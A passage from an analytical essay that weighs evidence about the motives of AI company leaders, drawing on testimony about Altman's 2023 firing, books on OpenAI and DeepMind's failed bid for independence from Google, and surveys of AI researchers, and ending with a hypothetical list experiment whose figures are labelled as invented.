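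Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports Toner's testimony, and Futurism's *Under Oath* reports Murati's statement about the safety review. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, supported Toner's account, saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the launch happened without any communication with it. Unlike Toner, Zilis works for Musk.

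The unresolved claim is the most serious one. Mowshowitz thinks that lying to one director about another to remove a third would justify dismissal by itself. Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that he had supported the idea at least once. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to have published the CSET brief that praised Anthropic. So a conversation like the one Hagey describes took place, but this doesn't establish what Altman said about McCauley.

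Hagey's one clear mistake in the table is about what Sutskever expected. Her claims about who told whom, and in what order, were much more accurate. This is unsurprising, because several people may witness a conversation or keep a message about it, while only Sutskever knew what he expected. Readers can usually trust a journalist's account of who knew what and when more than the same journalist's account of why people acted.

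### Sutskever's memo

Shortly before the firing, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining OpenAI's executives and setting them against each other. He worried about leaks, so he sent the memo in a form that would disappear. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

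OpenAI's lawyer showed that Sutskever's memo, though long and full of screenshots, repeated two claims from Murati that he had not checked with anyone else. She had said that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Asking Brockman "didn't occur to me", Sutskever said. He also admitted that he had known only second-hand whether Altman wanted GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety review, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

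Murati later gave her own account of the safety review under oath, so this part of the memo no longer depends on hearsay. The evidence for the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe is much weaker. As far as Sutskever knew, the directors didn't interview the other executives named in the memo as witnesses.

Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of why they had dismissed him. Hagey had reported that the directors kept quiet about their reasons partly to protect Murati as a source. They were counting on her to calm the staff, but she turned against them.

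Daily news reports of the trial also contained mistakes. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes it sound as if Sutskever had secretly been building a case for a year. In his deposition, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it hadn't seemed feasible. He collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says Murati complained that Musk was "creating chaos" among executives. Khaleej Times reports that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony better.

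### The law firm's review

In December 2023 OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and in March 2024 it published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Sutskever later agreed that the process was "rushed", and blamed the directors' inexperience.

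WilmerHale concluded that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings don't establish whether dismissing him was a good decision, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust, and little short of serious misconduct would oblige it to.

The distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than the summary suggests. One complaint was about whether Altman had told the truth about a safety review. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers for a reported $1,500 an hour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), testified that no board could accept it if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and misled people about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, but his reasoning holds. Directors who can't rely on what a chief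 executive tells them about safety reviews can't oversee safety, even if the products have been harmless so far.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reports that Taylor and Summers chose the lawyers. Both men had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that, at the trial, Musk's lawyer produced texts from the weekend after the firing in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should be on a new board. Altman answered that he had needed reassurance before returning, and that the old board had made the appointments. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Still, the people judging whether to keep Altman owed their seats to his return, and OpenAI released only their summary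 of the investigation.

### Altman's account and his motives

Altman testified that the firing was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had hardly explained it, according to Quartz (2026). He would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported. He agreed to return, to "run back into the burning building", only if the old board left and he got one that "would work with me". He also told the jury he was still committed to OpenAI's original mission, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

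Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified against Altman, saying he had misled people. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Toner as describing a "pattern of behavior" and saying there was "no one single cause". All four lost a fight with Altman or left his company, and Sutskever and Murati now run AI startups. But Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Testifying against its chief executive went against his financial interest, so he is probably the most credible of the four on whether people distrusted Altman.

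If their testimony is broadly right, it suggests that Altman was motivated more by control than by money. He has no direct stake in OpenAI. He confirmed at trial that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he had left out when he told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity. A sincere chief executive who accepted the "better us" argument would also want to keep control. But the argument would give him much less reason to mislead the directors responsible for checking that the company served its mission, unless he thought they would use the truth to stop him.

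The directors' motives are uncertain too. Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), but he probably didn't think he was risking much, because he expected the staff to take the news calmly. He changed sides when he realised that the company might collapse. In testimony that The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* quotes, he called this "a Hail Mary" to save a company he cared about, but someone protecting $4 billion would also have changed sides.

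Sutskever's deposition also gave more detail on a brief plan to merge with Anthropic. On the weekend after the firing, the directors spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it. He recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all, and said the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. Directors who put the mission above the company might reasonably have wanted to hand OpenAI to people they thought more careful. But Anthropic stood to gain control of its largest competitor, and Sutskever did not know which side had proposed the merger.

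### Later investigations and *The OpenAI Files*

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whom Kate Klonick interviewed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). Farrow and Marantz had memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei's memos are useful because he left OpenAI in 2020, so he can't simply have been repeating what Murati told Sutskever in 2023. He now runs OpenAI's main competitor, but he wrote his notes about Altman while they were still colleagues.

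In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files*, a compilation of news reports, public documents and former employees' statements about OpenAI's governance and leadership. It saves researchers a lot of time, but most of its contents were already public. The two groups also wanted to stop OpenAI from weakening its nonprofit's control, so they had little reason to look for material in the company's favour.

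The danger with compilations is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an insider would tell a damaging story with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so that hearing it has a likelihood ratio of 4. Three insiders who each saw the events for themselves would give

$$4^3=64,$$

which raises an even chance to about 98%. If a memo, a book and a compilation all repeat one insider's story, the ratio is still only 4, and an even chance rises to 80%. Readers often can't tell which situation they are in, because the books don't name their sources. Mowshowitz guessed that Murati was a key source for Hagey. If he was right, then Hagey's book and Sutskever's memo support each other less than they appear to.

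### Hao's thesis and the water figure

Critics of *Empire of AI* can say that Hao settled on her thesis before gathering her evidence. Her publisher says that she thought OpenAI "were the good guys" when she began covering the company in 2019. Publishers have a reason to promote stories of disillusionment, but if this one is true, she changed her mind about OpenAI. But she had also been reporting on what she calls AI colonialism for years before the book came out, and she now campaigns openly against the industry's direction. In an interview titled *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026), she describes a growing coalition of resistance.

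A strong thesis makes errors that support it harder to notice. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. In late 2025 the writer Andy Masley pointed out that this was about a thousand times too high, apparently because someone had confused litres with cubic metres, and Hao corrected it. A quick calculation could have caught the mistake. Google's plan allowed for 169 litres a second, which for each resident comes to

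$$\frac{169\times86{,}400}{88{,}000}\approx166\ \text{litres a day}.$$

That is roughly what one person uses at home. The original claim could be true only if each resident had lived on less than a glass of water a day.

Even with the corrected figure, one building might have used about as much water as a whole district, which is a lot in a dry region. The correction doesn't refute the claim in Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI* (2026) that Hao had uncovered attempts to take "massive amounts of freshwater" there. The mistake is a reason to check her numbers, especially the most striking ones, but it is little evidence about her chapters on the firing, which depend on different sources.

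Hagey's access to Altman creates the opposite risk, since a biographer may go easy on someone who keeps agreeing to interviews. She doesn't seem to have done so, as her account of the firing was among the most damaging in print. Most of its claims that witnesses later addressed turned out to be right.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders also tried to put AGI under a board that investors couldn't control, but they were negotiating with Google, which already owned the company. Parmy Olson tells the story in *Supremacy* (2024), a book about the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a ban on military uses of their technology and a promise of an ethics and safety board. The board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Later that year, Musk helped found OpenAI.

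Demis Hassabis and his co-founders then spent years trying to get a separate legal structure for DeepMind, with a public-interest purpose and independent oversight of its most powerful systems. They told employees about the plan in 2017. Talks with Google ended in 2021 without an agreement, as Olson first reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Google kept full control, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

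DeepMind responded publicly in 2021 that it had explored different structures within Google's parent company over the years, and that it had operational autonomy and the parent's full support. This confirms there were discussions, but not who ended them or why. Google had an obvious commercial reason to refuse, since it was covering DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year and wanted to use its research. Google's executives may also have sincerely thought that a public company would be more accountable than a board chosen by the founders.

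The DeepMind founders' attempt to gain independence from Google is fairly good evidence that they cared who would control AGI, because they pursued it for years with no obvious way to get richer from it. It is weaker evidence that they wanted limits on themselves, because independence would also have given them more power over their laboratory. How much more depends on whether the new overseers could have overruled them.

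Their conduct after Google refused shows their priorities. Hassabis stayed and led the merged laboratory. He had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, but he did not resign in February 2025 when Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Instead, he co-wrote the post announcing the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may have sincerely changed his mind as the world became more dangerous.

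Outsiders know much less about the negotiations between DeepMind and Google than about Altman's firing, because no lawsuit has forced the participants to testify or hand over their messages. Hassabis cooperated with Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), so it is a good source for his reasons but a weaker one for Google's. The draft agreements would be more useful than another interview, because they would show how much power the founders were willing to give to people they could not dismiss.

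## Surveys of AI researchers and of companies' stated goals

Surveys cover far more people and projects than the books and court testimony about a few executives, but in much less detail. Some researchers have read what AI projects publish about themselves and counted how many claim to be working for humanity. Others have asked AI researchers whom they trust and what worries them. Neither method can reveal what Sam Altman or Dario Amodei wants, but both help establish what is normal, which an outsider needs to know before treating a company's words as unusual.

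### What AI projects say they are for

In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every project working towards AGI, and found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search and found 72 active projects. It also categorised their stated goals: benefiting humanity, intellectual achievement, profit, animal welfare, protecting ecosystems, and "transhumanism", meaning the benefit of advanced beings such as the AGI itself. A project could have several goals, and a quarter of the projects stated none.

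The wider search also found projects that Baum had missed in 2017, so the comparison needs three columns.

| Stated goal | 2017, original list (45 projects) | 2017, after the wider search (70 projects) | 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting humanity | 19 (42%) | 33 (47%) | 38 (53%) |
| Intellectual achievement | 23 (51%) | 28 (40%) | 26 (36%) |
| Profit | 1 (2%) | 4 (6%) | 3 (4%) |
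| None stated | 10 (22%) | 17 (24%) | 18 (25%) |

Nearly half of the large apparent rise in humanitarian goals comes from a change in the search method. The new search found many private companies, and companies tend to say they are helping humanity, while universities tend to say they are advancing knowledge.

Only three projects in 2020 said they wanted to make a profit, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Three other companies explicitly rejected profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that many of the rest may want profit without saying so. They counted only explicit statements by a project or its team, not those of its parent organisation, so Google's commercial aims did not count as DeepMind's. They classed DeepMind as humanitarian because it spoke of "helping humanity tackle some of its greatest challenges".

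Their figures allow a rough test of what such a statement is worth. Of the 45 projects at for-profit companies, 26 stated a humanitarian goal, compared with 12 of the other 27. The likelihood ratio in favour of a project's being a business, given that it says it wants to benefit humanity, is therefore

$$\frac{26/45}{12/27}=1.3.$$

Projects that said they wanted to help humanity were slightly more likely than others to be businesses, but this is not evidence that they were insincere.

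Projects with humanitarian goals were slightly more likely to pay attention to safety. Eleven of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals worked on AGI safety or at least acknowledged the problem, compared with four of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. With so few projects, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The count also gives a hobbyist's project the same weight as DeepMind, and it predates Anthropic and xAI. Today it is mainly useful as a base rate, showing that benefiting humanity was already the most common stated goal of AGI projects by 2020.

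### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

AI researchers are better placed than most people to judge AI companies. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card, but only 524 people (17%) answered any of the survey.

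In one question, respondents rated how much they would trust an organisation that could strongly shape advanced AI to do so "in the best interests of the public". The options were 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organisations chosen at random, so roughly 100 to 130 people rated each organisation. The American public had answered similar questions in 2018.

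| Organisation | AI researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| European Union | 1.98 | Not asked |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 (as an example of a nonprofit) |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | Not asked |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

OpenAI received the highest trust rating among the companies, but its lead over Google was within the margin of error, and no company averaged "a fair amount" of trust. These ratings are now dated, since they were collected three years before ChatGPT and only six months after OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary.

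Even at the time, the trust ratings were an uncertain guide to motives. A researcher might distrust a company because it seemed greedy or because it seemed incompetent, and the question didn't separate the two. Most respondents worked at universities and would have known the companies largely through their papers, their announcements and the press. Ratings also varied with respondents' backgrounds. Those who had gone to university in China gave the Chinese company Tencent an average of 1.59, compared with 0.54 from those who had gone to university in the United States.

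Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to, but answering a questionnaire did not commit them to doing so.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have focused on AI's risks and on policy. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and the share was about the same in industry as in universities.

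People in the industry didn't mention extinction more often than academics did. This is mild evidence against the theory that they talk about it mainly to advertise their products, though most researchers in industry don't work for frontier developers. The question's wording also matters a great deal, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but worries most about surveillance would not be among the 3%.

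Opinions about training AI on other people's work matched respondents' interests slightly more closely. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of researchers in industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were even more likely than the public to want companies to get the creator's explicit permission. Working in industry may make people more sympathetic to it, or people who already sympathise may be more likely to work there.

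Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that a developer's leaders can't defend racing by saying that most experts approve of it. It doesn't establish that researchers had become more afraid of extinction since the London survey, because people can want to slow down for other reasons.

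*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July staff letter that called for tools to slow automated AI research, is a petition, though it is sometimes treated as a survey of the companies' employees. It describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Nobody knows how many employees read the letter and declined to sign, so it can't show what share of them agree. One advantage over an anonymous survey is that some powerful people signed by name, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. But the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort and do not commit any company to slowing down, so even the powerful ones gave up little by signing.

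Outside experts have also graded the companies' conduct for an index published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. These grades are more useful than the 2019 trust ratings because they are tied to particular practices. They are still poor measures of motive, since a company can fail through inexperience or a shortage of staff. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but few people would conclude that the two companies' deepest aims had changed that quickly.

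### Who answers, and what they will admit

A good survey can establish how common a belief is in a defined group, but only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. Since about 17.3% of the researchers invited had taken part, the share among everyone invited could in principle have been as low as

$$0.173\times0.68\approx12\%$$

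if all the others disagreed, or as high as

$$0.173\times0.68+0.827\approx94\%$$

if they all agreed. Neither extreme is believable, but only an assumption about the people who stayed silent rules them out.

Zhang and colleagues found that people in industry were less likely to answer their survey than academics, and that researchers with stronger publication records were less likely to answer than others. The survey therefore probably underrepresented senior researchers at AI companies, whose motives would be among the most interesting.

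Staff at a frontier developer have further reasons to ignore a stranger's questionnaire. They may be unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow, their employer may forbid them to answer, and some will remember that OpenAI once threatened the equity of former staff who criticised it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll by a commercial firm, Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 40% mentioned fear of losing equity and 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist.

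The 82% figure is less alarming than the article's title suggests. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the figure would include an engineer who didn't challenge an exaggerated claim about a product's speed. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. But if fear of losing shares is even half as common among those staff, it will affect what they say to pollsters as well as in meetings.

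People who do answer may choose whatever makes them look good. Few will tell an interviewer that they joined a company for its pay rather than its mission. Which answers look good also depends on where someone works. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers. All those at frontier companies said that they regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their employers encouraged this. One interviewee said that people at universities, by contrast, feared losing funding if they raised the subject. Academics may therefore play down a fear that employees of frontier developers would feel free, or even expected, to express. More sceptical interviewees added that the companies' dependence on investors gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

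A larger sample still wouldn't show what the decision-makers think. Suppose ten people make all the important decisions at a developer with 5,000 staff. A random sample of 500 employees would include one of them on average, and if the survey was anonymous, nobody could identify that person's answers. The London team complained that researchers' varied opinions are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom run AI companies. Anyone trying to infer the companies' motives has the opposite problem, because those few people's private views matter most and an anonymous survey can't separate them from everyone else's.

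### How a list experiment could measure money and prestige

Surveys can still reveal a good deal about the staff, including motives they would rather hide. A list experiment, which political scientists have used to study racial prejudice, lets people admit something without identifying themselves. Respondents read a list of statements and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. Some respondents, chosen at random, get a list with one extra, embarrassing statement.

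Suppose 2,000 employees of a developer agree to take part, and researchers randomly divide them into four groups of 500. All the figures here are invented.

| Group | What its members see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Four ordinary reasons for taking the job: I liked the team, I already lived nearby, a friend worked there, I wanted a change | 2.10 true on average |
| B | The same four, plus "I would have refused at half the pay" | 2.50 true on average |
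| C | The same four, plus "I wanted the prestige" | 2.65 true on average |
| D | A direct question: "Would you have refused at half the pay?" | 15% say yes |

Because chance alone decided who went into which group, the ordinary reasons should be about equally common in all of them. The extra statement accounts for the difference:

$$\text{pay: }2.50-2.10=0.40\qquad\text{prestige: }2.65-2.10=0.55$$

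If someone in group B answers "3", neither the employer nor the researchers can tell whether pay was one of the three. About 40% of staff would have refused the job at half the pay, and about 55% wanted the prestige. In group D, which was asked directly, only 15% admitted that pay mattered this much, so about 25% of staff would probably have hidden it.

This privacy makes the estimates much less precise. If the answers in groups A and B have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 40% is

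$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}}\approx0.12,$$

or 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for the direct question. With 50 people in each group it would be 39 points, which makes the method useless for a small safety team, let alone a board of directors. Privacy also fails for anyone in group B who answers "5", because all five statements must then be true. Researchers therefore choose ordinary reasons that seldom all apply to the same person.

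The experiment would require the company's cooperation, and the company's reaction would also be informative. A developer that let outsiders run the experiment and publish the results regardless of what they found would risk some embarrassment, especially if it suspected that most of its staff were there for the money.

A high figure for pay wouldn't prove that the staff were indifferent to the mission, because a researcher may care about both. A better extra statement would make the two motives conflict, such as "I would stay if the company dropped its mission and doubled my pay". Even then, the method helps only with people who know their own motives and want to hide them. It can't detect the kind of self-deception that Yoshua Bengio described in himself, because someone who has come to believe that staying is best for the world will sincerely leave the embarrassing statement out of the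 count.
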